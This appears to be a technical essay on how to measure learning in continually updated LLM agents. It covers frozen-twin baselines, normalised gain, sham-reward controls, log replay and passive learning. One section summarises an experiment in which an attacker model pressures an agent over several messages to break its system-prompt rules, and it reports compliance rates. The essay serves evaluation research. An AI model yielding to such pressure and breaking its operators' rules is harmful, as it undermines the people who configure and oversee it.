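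Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesise that GRPO preserves checks because it reinforces whole attempts that earned a high reward, including the checks in them. They suggest that the SDPO teacher, which already has extra information, may favour going straight to an answer without the steps needed to find it. Another possible reason is that SDPO trains the student on its own attempts. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, 2026) found distillation more stable when the student trained on a teacher's good attempts than on its own attempts, which the teacher can correct only locally, after the student has gone wrong.

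### Taking the final agents apart

In an appendix, Mirtaheri and colleagues took the final agents that two combined methods had produced on one task order, and tested each with either its adapter or its stored attempts removed. On the streams the agents had learned from, the complete agent beat both reduced versions in all eight comparisons. On the library bugs, for example, one complete agent succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the adapter alone and 23.6% for the stored attempts alone. On the file chores, the adapter alone did worse than the frozen agent, so those weight changes apparently worked only with the context in which the agent had learned them. But the agents had already trained on all these tasks, so they may have memorised specific solutions.

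The same agents also attempted tasks from the other environments, where memorised solutions couldn't help. Stored attempts from each of the other three environments raised success on the library bugs and lowered it on the file chores. Adapters alone had mixed effects. Small differences in these tests mean little, since the frozen agent scored 30.8% on the database tasks in one round and 26.8% in another.

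### A stream where weight updates won

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking. Its system trains an adapter while the deployed agent works, and stores recent conversations in a replay buffer so each one can contribute to many updates. The agent, Qwen3-8B, has to obey several complex rules in its system prompt while another model tries, over several messages, to make it break them. The attacks reduced the untrained agent's compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%.

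The stream had 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20, and the agent tried each scenario once during training. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every block and tested it on earlier and later blocks. PPO and REINFORCE++ in the table are reinforcement-learning rules that can learn from a single attempt, unlike GRPO.

| Learning method | Success on future blocks | Forgetting | Final checkpoint, all blocks |
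|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 27.2% |
| Context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The final scores of 75.2% and 24.1% are not prequential, because the last checkpoint had already trained on every block in the test. Success on future blocks is more comparable to the scores from Mirtaheri and colleagues, and SDPO still leads context by 33 points on that measure. The checkpoints behind that figure had trained on an average of 40 scenarios and the final one on 100, so we cannot tell how much of SDPO's further rise to 75.2% came from practice on the test scenarios.

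The kind of task is one of several differences that could explain why context did so well in one study and so badly in the other. A past attempt can show an agent how a library or an app works, and the agent can copy that directly. Resisting pressure to break rules is more of a habit, and old conversations may not teach it. They may even do harm, since they fill the context with the attacker's arguments. The context agent ended 3 points below the agent that learned nothing.

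The two studies also differed in feedback. Mirtaheri and colleagues could choose from 16 attempts per round when they filled the context. The frozen agent succeeded in 13.4% of attempts on the library bugs, so if all the bugs were equally hard, 16 attempts would include at least one success 90% of the time. A deployed agent with one attempt per task would have a success to store only 13% of the time, so its context would contain fewer good examples, or many more failures. Fallah and colleagues used single attempts, which is closer to ordinary deployment.

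An agent's score also depends on which attempts its context contains. On the database stream, the two policies that kept only successes gained about 4 points over the frozen agent, while the two that kept failures did no better than it. If the context agent in CLaaS had mostly its own failed defences in context, a better selection of attempts might have helped it.

The amount of training may better explain why SDPO was slightly worse than no learning in one study and the best method in the other. CLaaS could keep a conversation in the buffer for up to 50 updates under SDPO, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues took three SDPO steps per task. But more reuse isn't always better, since REINFORCE++ improved as the limit rose to 25 updates and became unstable at 50. A direct test would swap the conditions, with one attempt per task on the four agent streams and successful defences provided as context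 on the attack stream.

*EvoTest* rewrites an agent's prompt, memory and settings after each episode of a text game. It outperformed online fine-tuning without updating any weights. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite ASCENT (Lu and Gong, 2026), which updates persistent weights over a stream of agent tasks. Its title describes the method as self-distillation of verified experience. If "verified" means that only confirmed successes reach the training data, ASCENT would avoid the failed attempts that SDPO trains on. Comparing the two on the same streams would show whether that helps.

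### Abilities the stream never uses

An agent that repairs database queries for six months could lose much of its ability in French without any change in its average score on the stream. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that their main results do not measure this kind of loss, and their tests in other environments cover only a few agents from one task order. The forgetting scores in CLaaS cover only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so they provide no evidence about the agent's coding or arithmetic. Even a skill that earlier tasks in the stream required can disappear unnoticed if such tasks stop arriving.

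Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* against combining evidence from separate tests. If one agent retains old skills on one benchmark and another agent learns quickly on a second, that does not show that a single agent can do both over a long deployment. Evaluators therefore have to run the probe set on the same agent that produced the stream average, at least at the start and end of the stream.

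## The frozen twin as a baseline

An agent's success rate can rise over a stream of tasks even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose a support agent resolves 40% of its tickets in March and 60% in April. April's tickets may have been easier, or the company may have repaired a search tool the agent relies on. A frozen twin would face the same tickets with the same tools. If it resolved 40% in March and 58% in April, learning would explain only 2 of the 20 points. A twin can also reveal learning when the agent's success rate stays flat. If the agent stays at 40% while its twin falls to 30%, the work has become harder and learning has offset the 10-point drop.

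In one task in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), even an agent with no memory should score higher at the end than at the start. The agent reads 90 scans of a radio band, one at a time, and after each scan reports the channels that transmitters use. The grader checks every report against all 13 channels, but more of them are visible in the later scans. Five channels dominate the first 30 scans, and all 13 become active only in the last 30.

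### Gain and headroom

For a single task t, the gain is

$$g_t = s_t^{\text{learner}} - s_t^{\text{twin}}$$

Mirtaheri and colleagues' stream experiments included a baseline like the frozen twin, an agent that learned nothing. Anything that shifts both agents' scores by the same amount cancels out of the gain, but difficulty doesn't always shift them equally. Both agents succeed on a trivial task and fail on an impossible one, so the gain is zero however much the learner has learned. Gain can therefore grow over a stream partly because the tasks move into the middle range of difficulty, so an evaluator should look at both score curves as well as the difference between them.

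Raw gains are hard to average when one task pays out in profit and another in saved database queries. Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the twin's average score and the maximum:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar{s}^{\text{ learner}} - \bar{s}^{\text{ twin}}}{s_{\max} - \bar{s}^{\text{ twin}}}$$

If the maximum score is 1, a strong agent that scores 0.82 against its twin's 0.80 has gained 0.02 of a possible 0.20, or 10% of its headroom. A weak agent that scores 0.50 against its twin's 0.30 has gained 0.20 of a possible 0.70, or 29%. The weak agent's raw gain is ten times as large, but its share of headroom is less than three times as large. The weak agent's customer gets 20 more successes per 100 tasks, compared with two more for the strong agent's customer.

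The ratio becomes unstable when the twin scores near the ceiling, because the headroom in the denominator shrinks. On a test of 100 tasks, one extra success by the learner adds 1.4 percentage points to the normalised gain if the twin scores 0.30, 5 points if it scores 0.80, and 50 points if it scores 0.98. With the twin at 0.98, a learner with 97, 98 or 99 successes has a normalised gain of −50%, 0% or +50%, and one with 90 successes has a normalised gain of −400%. One such test can dominate the average over a whole benchmark. Evaluators should leave out tests on which the twin scores close to the maximum, and report raw gain alongside the ratio.

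### Why both agents should get the same tasks

Giving both agents the same tasks also makes the measured gain more precise. For two scores A and B,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$$

Tasks that are hard for the learner are usually hard for its twin, so the covariance between their scores is positive, which lowers the variance of the difference.

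Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with success rates of 90% for the learner and 80% for the twin, and half are hard, with rates of 30% and 20%. The learner's true gain over the twin is 10 points. If each agent gets its own random set of 100 tasks and attempts each task once, the standard error of the measured gain is 7.0 points. If both get the same 100 tasks, it is 5.6 points. With 16 attempts per task, using the same tasks reduces the standard error from 4.5 points to 1.4, because repeated attempts average out random variation in the results and shared tasks remove differences in difficulty between the two sets.

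These figures treat the learner as fixed. They leave out the variation between runs and task orders, which pairing does not reduce.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues admit a task to their benchmark only if it meets three conditions. First, systems must start well below the maximum score, and the knowledge they lack must be specific to the environment, so that a stronger base model cannot supply it. Second, the separate problems within the task, called instances, must share some hidden structure. Third, early instances must produce feedback that helps with later ones. A chain of questions from an existing benchmark would fail these conditions because the questions are independent. Two or three experts in the field then check that each task is realistic and that experience should improve performance on it.

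Six tasks passed. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure table names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The benchmark tested 12 systems on models that were current in spring 2026. The table shows some of the results in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. Normalised reward compares every system with one reference, GPT-5.4 without any history, instead of with the system's own twin.

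| How the system keeps experience | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 |
| Mem0: extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 |
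| ACE: edits a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 |

Even the best system captured only a quarter of its headroom. Mem0 matched the full history on gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better than the full history with Gemini, so Asawa and colleagues go too far in concluding that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems.

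Gain and reward can also rank systems differently. The notepad with Sonnet gained far more than the notepad with GPT-5.4 but ended with a lower reward, because its frozen twin was much weaker, though the margins on reward overlap. A developer who wants to know which system learns would look at gain, while a customer would look at reward.

Gains varied widely by task and were clearest in sales forecasting and radio monitoring. In the database task, the best system's twin often scored zero while the learner did not, so much of the gain came from the twin's failures. In a task on disease studies, the learner and twin both scored near zero, although the experts had judged the hidden structure learnable.

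Asawa and colleagues also measure gain separately for the first instance after the environment changes and for later instances. Gain on the first instance must come from what the agent learned before the change, while later gain can come from feedback on the new conditions. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on those first instances.

All 12 systems kept their weights fixed, so the results provide no evidence about weight updates. The same design would work for an agent that updates its weights, but the evaluator would have to decide exactly what the twin should lack.

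### Which twin answers which question

According to *Continual Learning Exam*, experience can change an agent's weights, its stored state, or both. A frozen twin can therefore go without the weight changes, the state changes, or both, and each choice measures something different.

| Twin | What the learner's lead over it measures |
|---|---|
| Original checkpoint with empty memory | Everything the agent has learned |
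| Original weights with the learner's memory | How much the current agent depends on its weight changes |
| Frozen weights with a memory that the twin builds itself | What weight updates add to an agent that already keeps notes |
| Same number of updates with uninformative rewards | How much of the gain depends on the feedback |

The two twins with a memory are easy to confuse and can lead to very different results. In the library-bug tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, removing the adapter lowered one final agent's score by 20 points, partly because the agent had practised on those tasks. Over the stream, however, adding GRPO to context raised the score by only about 4 points. A company deciding whether to pay for weight updates needs a comparison with the twin that builds its own memory.

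Memory can also hurt performance. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, removed stored entries one at a time from the memories of four systems and measured the effect on later tasks. Between 12% and 33% of the entries lowered performance, depending on the system and the task. A twin that inherits the learner's memory could therefore score below a twin with no memory, which would make the learner's lead look too large.

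An incomplete reset would be especially damaging in *AhaBench* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles and other problems. It repeats the same seven puzzle stories across languages and schedules, so anything left over from an earlier run could contain the solution. Its rules require clearing the agent's state before every sequence of seven stories and starting the comparison episodes from that cleared state.

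### Gains from random rewards

Training can raise a score even when the feedback is worthless. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards reflected correct answers. All 29.1 points would look like learning from feedback if the baseline were a frozen twin, but only 7.7 points remain when the baseline is a twin trained on random rewards. The effect depended on the model, and random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

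Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can raise a token's probability, typically to 20% above its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach that limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, so clipping mainly restrains less likely tokens. Random updates would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90%.

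Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. They gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate was zero. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

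The frozen baseline was also too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template reduced the untrained Qwen model's score, so some of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, differed from official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that training should at least improve scores more than a better prompt alone does. A frozen twin therefore needs a prompt that suits it.

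Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They calculate that the clipped part of the update is at least 17 times smaller than the rest. This alone does not rule out an effect from clipping, because a small bias can build up over time while random updates largely cancel out. Their experiments are more convincing, because random rewards often still improved the Qwen model with clipping switched off. They also report gains for a Llama model further trained on a stronger model's reasoning, but this is weak evidence against contamination because the Llama model's base and teacher both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. They argue that stronger models benefit more because fewer of their wrong answers can earn a reward by chance.

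Better evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used checkpoints from different stages of OLMo 2's training. Its arithmetic problems were newly generated, so memorised test questions cannot explain the gains from random rewards. At the end of general pretraining, random rewards added 4.3 points on average. Slightly later, after some training on more selective data, they added 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

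Mao and colleagues think that such a model has skills it does not yet use reliably, and that the prompt can bring them out. In one experiment, they replaced each mathematics question with random tokens. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run exceeded 23% without it. They acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

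*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the question as open, partly because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. It also reports that the original gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model. Several causes probably contribute, and all of them could raise the score of a deployed agent that has learned nothing from its users.

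### Building a sham-trained twin

A sham-trained twin gets as many updates as the learner, but from uninformative feedback, like a placebo in a drug trial. Coin tosses are a poor choice of reward for GRPO. If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, there is a 44% chance that all 16 attempts at a task will fail, in which case the learner gets no update from them. Coin tosses almost never give 16 equal rewards, so the sham twin would train on nearly every task. Shuffling the real rewards among the attempts at each task is better, because it keeps the number of successes and removes only the information about which attempts succeeded.

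The appropriate sham update depends on the update rule. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld with GRPO and an additional loss for predicting the next observation. Agents trained with shuffled or random prediction targets had an average success rate of 78.8%, compared with 68.6% for those trained with the correct targets. In a second pair of runs, the rates were 67.9% and 57.9%, respectively. A control with the same computation but no prediction targets reached 48.6%. There were too few runs to show that incorrect targets work better, but the results undermine the idea that learning to predict the environment caused the gain.

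A sham update can also leave out just one part of the real update. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), each real update combined learning from rewards with rehearsal of an old answer, while reference copies received only the rehearsal. The copies received the same number of updates, but their weights may not have moved by the same amount.

One sham twin isn't enough, because the results vary so much. At the checkpoint where random rewards added 26.8 points, four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, so even the eight-run average has a standard error of about 10 points. At another checkpoint from the same stage, random rewards lowered accuracy by an average of 11.8 points. A learner could beat a sham twin that training had damaged and still be worse than the original model, so evaluators need the frozen twin as well.

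### When the twin cannot get the same task

If the learner fixes a bug in a code repository it shares with the twin, the twin has nothing left to fix. Each agent therefore needs its own copy of the repository, database or mailbox. These copies diverge as the agents work. After the learner has tidied its copy for a month, the next task may be easier there than in the twin's copy, and the measured gain then reflects both better weights and a better environment.

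An evaluator can separate the effect of the weight updates from the effect of the repository's state by testing both agents in both copies of the repository. Suppose the learner succeeds on 70% of tasks in its own copy and 60% in the twin's, while the twin succeeds on 62% in the learner's copy and 50% in its own. With each agent in its own copy, the learner leads by 20 percentage points. With both in the same copy, it leads by only 8 or 10 points, so the rest comes from the state of the repository. A learner and its twin are still easier to compare than two learners with different histories.

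Benchmarks can restore the environment before every task, but Huang and Ma point out that this may be impossible in continual settings. Nobody can copy a live market or a client's bank account. The frozen twin could still propose actions in such settings without carrying them out, but the evaluator could then grade only its next step.

Human users cause a similar problem because they react to what an agent does. If the learner asks for an invoice number, the user's next message contains one. A twin that would have asked for something else cannot sensibly continue from that message, so a recorded conversation allows a fair comparison of only one response at a time. Simulated users can continue both conversations, but they may not behave like real users.

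Over months, users also change what they ask for. If the learner improves, they may trust it with harder jobs that they would never have given the twin. Running the twin on those jobs measures how much better the learner handles its current work, but not how the service would have developed if the agent had never learned.

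## Comparing checkpoints that have had different experience

Comparing an agent with its frozen twin shows how much the agent has gained from learning. Comparing two agents that have both learned is harder, because they may differ in their update rules and experience. Suppose an insurer and a bank deploy support agents that start from the same checkpoint but use different update rules. Six months later, the insurer's agent scores 62% on a common test and the bank's scores 54%. The insurer's agent may have scored higher because its update rule is better, because its customers provided more useful experience, or because its rule happens to suit that kind of experience.

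### Two rules and two streams

To separate these explanations, an evaluator needs to know how each rule would have done with each experience stream, meaning the ordered tasks, attempts and feedback that an agent meets in deployment. Call the insurer's rule and stream rule 1 and E1, and the bank's rule 2 and E2. Suppose the full results, in percent, would be:

| | Stream E1 | Stream E2 | Average |
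|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 62 | 50 | 56 |
| Rule 2 | 60 | 54 | 57 |
| Average | 61 | 52 | |

The real deployments provide only the 62 and the 54. With all four scores, the evaluator can calculate the average effect of using rule 1 instead of rule 2, and of learning from E1 instead of E2:

$$\text{rule effect} = \frac{(62-60)+(50-54)}{2} = -1, \qquad \text{stream effect} = \frac{(62-50)+(60-54)}{2} = +9$$

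These two effects add up to the 8-point lead of the insurer's agent. Rule 1 is slightly worse on average, but the insurer's agent leads because E1 was the better stream to learn from.

Which rule is better also depends on the stream. Rule 1 leads by 2 points on E1 and trails by 4 on E2, an interaction of 6 points. A vendor that wants one rule for all its customers therefore needs to know what share of them have each kind of stream. If a share p have streams like E1 and the rest have streams like E2, rule 1's average lead is 2p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only if p is more than two-thirds.

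Each score comes from one training run, and a second run would give a different score. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 2 points, the rule and stream effects also have standard errors of 2 points, and the interaction has one of 4. The stream effect of 9 would then be clear, but the rule effect and the interaction could both be noise. Fallah and colleagues ran each method in their attack experiments nine times, with three orders of the data and three training runs per order. This design also shows how much of the variation comes from task order and how much from chance in training. However, more runs on E1 and E2 cannot show how the rules would do at a third company.

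### Replaying a recorded stream

One way to fill in a missing score is stream replay, which trains another learner on one agent's recorded experience. To estimate how rule 2 would have done on E1, the evaluator trains the shared starting checkpoint with rule 2 on the insurer's logs, in their original order. Both rules then learn from identical data, and no customer has to take part.

But, as with a frozen twin, the logs only show how customers responded to the first agent's actions.

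Some rules can't use another agent's logs. GRPO, for example, needs several attempts at each task, and a log of live work usually contains only one. A self-distillation rule that relies on written feedback would learn little from a log of thumbs-up ratings.

Replay does give an unbiased answer for one simple class of learners. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, studied contextual bandits, which are algorithms that see a situation, choose one of K options and learn the payoff of that option only. Their application was the Yahoo front page, where an algorithm chose a news article to highlight for each visitor and the payoff was a click. The method works like this:

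1. For a while, the site shows visitors randomly chosen articles. It logs what it knows about each visitor, the article shown, and whether the visitor clicked.
2. The evaluator goes through the logged visits in order and runs the new algorithm on each one to see which article it would have shown.
3. If the choice matches the logged article, the evaluator counts the payoff and lets the algorithm learn from the visit.
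4. If the choice does not match, the evaluator skips the visit and leaves the algorithm exactly as it was.

The result is unbiased if the visits are independent draws from one distribution and the logging system chose every option with equal probability. Each visit then has a 1/K chance of producing a match, whatever the algorithm prefers, so the matching visits are distributed like live ones. Li and colleagues prove that every possible history is as likely in the replay as it would be in live use. The method can also handle unequal random choices by discarding more visits. The main cost is data, since collecting T matches takes K × T logged visits on average. (The proof assumes that the log never runs out. With a finite log, the number of matches is random, and the estimate may be slightly biased.)

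Li and colleagues checked the replay method against live traffic, using about 40 million visits logged over ten days in 2009, with about 20 articles available at any moment. Replay gave click rates very close to the live ones for a policy that did not learn from the replayed visits. Business rules missing from the logs shifted the live rates of algorithms that did learn, so the researchers calculated each algorithm's ratio of replayed to live click rate and compared the ratios between pairs of algorithms. The ratios rose and fell together from day to day, so replay could still compare the algorithms reliably.

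An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in a single replay. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that commits forever to a good or a bad option depending on its first visitor. Its average payoff is 0.5, but each run gives 0 or 1, however long the log is. An agent whose first few updates determine what it tries later could have a similar problem, so the evaluator should repeat the replay with the logged tasks in different orders.

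Language agents usually violate both conditions. A deployed agent strongly favours some actions over others, and one action can affect the next ten tasks. Exact matches would also be extremely rare. If an agent has ten options at each of 20 steps, a randomly generated episode would match its choices once in 10²⁰ tries, and free text offers far more than ten options. The method is still useful for single choices from a short menu. If a company sent each of 5,000 randomly selected tickets to one of five specialist tools at random, about 1,000 of the assignments would match the choices of any given routing algorithm.

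### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses all the logged episodes and adjusts how much each one counts. The weight of an episode is the probability that the new agent would have taken the logged actions, divided by the probability that the old agent would take them:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything that happened before it, and π is an agent's probability of taking that action. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to act as it did in an episode, that episode counts double. The weighted average of the logged scores is then an unbiased estimate of the new agent's score, as long as the old agent had some chance of doing everything the new one might do.

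The ratios multiply across steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 13,800 after 100 steps, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. A few episodes can therefore largely determine the estimate. Roughly, n weighted episodes provide as much information as n/E[w²] episodes from the new agent itself, where E[w²] is the average squared weight. If the ratio at each step is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, E[w²] is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, so 1,000 weighted episodes provide as much information as about 370 from the new agent. If the ratio is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, E[w²] is about 5 billion, and no realistic log is long enough. For a language model, every token counts as a step, and an episode can contain 10,000 tokens. At that length, even ratios of 0.9 and 1.1 give an E[w²] of about 10⁴³.

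Training systems usually deal with this by applying a ratio to each token separately and limiting its influence, which makes training more stable but introduces bias. An agent's own records have the same problem because an older checkpoint produced them. Fallah and colleagues also limit these ratios, and attribute the instability at their longest buffer setting to the growing mismatch between the old and current weights. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises the same concern about replaying whole attempts while a model changes.

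Agents built on different language models are harder to compare because each logged probability belongs to a token, and two model families may divide the same text into different tokens. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Ram and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each word and divides the total equally among the other model's tokens for that word. If a word has a total log-probability of −3 and the other model splits it into three tokens, each gets −1. The total for the word is correct, but the values for individual tokens are only approximate, and any misalignment introduces a multiplicative error into the weight.

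### Matched tasks

Another approach is to give both learners the same tasks in the same order and let each make its own attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues used this design to compare weight updates with context. In this design, E1 refers only to the insurer's tasks, not to the attempts and feedback recorded there.

Comparing checkpoints that have had different experience tests whole learning systems, including how well each agent gathers experience. If one agent gets more informative answers because it asks better questions, its update rule gets credit for the result. That is fair to a customer, who will use the whole system, but it does not show which update rule produces more learning from the same data. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they compare ways of choosing what stays in context, since every run produced its own attempts and context.

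Matched tasks and replay can rank update rules differently. Suppose an agent trained with rule 1 tries unusual approaches and solves 30 of 100 hard tasks, while one trained with rule 2 solves 15 but learns more from each success. Rule 2 would probably do better in a replay where both learn from the same 15 successes, but rule 1 could still do better on matched tasks, where its agent has twice as many successes to learn from.

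Matched tasks also require an environment that can restart from the same state, so they rarely suit live work with customers.

### The passive learner

Stream replay would be a good substitute for deployment if a learner could learn as much from another agent's experience as from its own. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with networks that learn to play Atari games. Each network estimates the future score for every possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

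In the basic design, two networks with the same architecture start from different random weights. The active network plays the game, and both train on the same batches of its experience in the same order. The passive network plays only during tests. Training lasts for 200 rounds of a million steps each, and after every round both networks play 500,000 steps in a separate test.

Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two networks on average preferred different actions in more than 75% of the situations in the data. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions.

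A second design is closer to replaying logs from a shared checkpoint. The researchers trained a network partway, copied it and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The two started with the same weights, so the data at first matched the copy's own behaviour, but the copy's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Held and Hein's 1963 experiment on vision inspired this work. They coupled two kittens so that both saw their surroundings move in the same way, but only one controlled the movement. Only that kitten learned to use its vision properly. The other was a yoked control, an animal that experiences the same events as its partner but cannot influence them. Because both animals have the same experience, any difference between them must come from control over it. The passive network is the equivalent of the yoked kitten.

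### Why the passive learner fails

Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes of the performance gap. The first was bootstrapping, in which a network uses its own estimates of later values as training targets, so errors can compound. When the passive network was trained on the active network's targets instead, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active network, but the gap shrank only slightly. Performance also collapsed when a copied network trained without bootstrapping, using only the scores that followed each action. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem worse but does not cause it.

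The second possible cause was that the data contained few examples of actions the active agent considered bad. Suppose moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 4. An active agent that wrongly values moving right at 12 will try it, get a poor result and correct its estimate. A passive learner with the same error sees almost no examples of moving right, so it keeps the error and moves right every time when tested.

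Several results support this explanation. The passive network did substantially better, relative to the active one, when the active agent took more random actions. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse, so too little training did not explain the gap. The strongest evidence is that the gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%.

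The third possible cause was that a flexible network extrapolates wrongly from common actions to rare ones. Sharing the active network's lower layers with the passive one reduced the performance gap, and when the passive network trained only its final layer, it performed about as well as the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that gaps in the data and wrong extrapolation combine to make the passive network perform worse.

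### Language models that learn from each other's attempts

The effect may be much weaker in language models. They start out highly competent, and most of their update rules change the probability of text directly, without estimating a value for every possible action. Training on another model's answers often works well. Even among the Atari networks, the gap shrank greatly, and in some games closed, when the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates for all actions. Self-distillation is somewhat similar because the teacher provides probabilities for tokens the student did not choose.

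Two recent studies mixed attempts from different language models during reinforcement learning. In one, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, one of them specialised in mathematics, on the same problems. Adding each model's attempts directly to the other's training data lowered their average accuracy. The added attempts helped the stronger model during parts of training but made learning harder for the weaker one.

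The same study suggests that sharing the attempts themselves caused the problem. When the models shared only their rewards, so that each model's attempts could be compared with the other's results, both usually did at least as well as with ordinary GRPO. The best method, much like Fu and colleagues' TSRL, gave a model one of the other's correct solutions only when all its own attempts at the problem had failed. But each result in this comparison comes from a single training run, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

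In *Sharing is Caring*, Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) report large benefits from sharing. They work for Gensyn, which runs a network for training models collectively. They trained eight small Qwen models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, and each model learned from eight sets of attempts per round. The table shows the total reward over all models and rounds.

| Own sets | Sets from other models | Total reward |
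|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

An equal mix did best, and the scores fluctuated more as the share from other models grew. But only the runs with sharing could discard sets with no learning signal, such as those where every attempt failed, and some or all of the improvement may come from this filtering. A fairer baseline would let each model generate extra sets of its own and discard the useless ones. The eight models also had the same architecture and size, so their attempts were probably more alike than those of two agents that had spent months in different companies.

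Memory can also make an agent perform worse. *XferAgent* (2026) transfers experience between agents without changing their weights. In one of its tests, every competing memory method did worse than using no memory with one of the models.

These results suggest that how much an agent loses by learning from another agent's logs depends on how different the two agents are and how much of its own experience the learner also gets. They don't establish how large that loss is for a deployed agent. Dong and colleagues' consolidation method is a useful compromise because the student writes its own response to each recorded situation, although the situations still come from the agent that made the log.

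### Own experience in a crossed design

If a crossed design uses replay to fill in the missing combinations of update rule and experience stream, each rule has an advantage on its own stream. Rule 1 learned from E1 while acting but learns from E2 only through a recording, and the reverse is true of rule 2.

Suppose the scores in the first table are what each rule would achieve by learning from its own attempts, and learning from a recording instead lowers the score by 5 points under either rule. The evaluator would measure 45 instead of 50 for rule 1 on E2, and 55 instead of 60 for rule 2 on E1. The rule effect would still be −1 and the stream effect +9, because the two losses cancel out. But rule 1 would now lead by 7 points on E1 and trail by 9 on E2, so the interaction would grow from 6 points to 16. Replay would account for 10 of those 16 points, making each rule seem better suited to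 its own company than it is.

If one rule is worse at learning from recordings, the averages change too. If rule 1 lost 8 points and rule 2 lost 2, the measured rule effect would be −4 and the stream effect +12. The evaluator would conclude that rule 2 is clearly better, when most of its lead comes from losing fewer points when it learns from other agents' data.

An evaluator can roughly estimate how much performance is lost by learning passively by training several yoked copies of rule 1's agent. Each copy begins from the same starting checkpoint and learns from the original agent's logs, using rule 1 but different random choices in training. The copies' average shortfall from the original agent is the estimate. The shortfall is probably larger when the logs come from a different rule's agent, because that agent's behaviour is less similar.

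Another option is to record a third stream with the frozen starting checkpoint and replay it to both rules, so that neither has the advantage of learning from its own data. This still ranks the rules as passive learners, though, and that ranking may vary from task to task. When Ostrovski and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, QR-DQN, as the passive learner, it did significantly better than the usual one in some games and worse in others.

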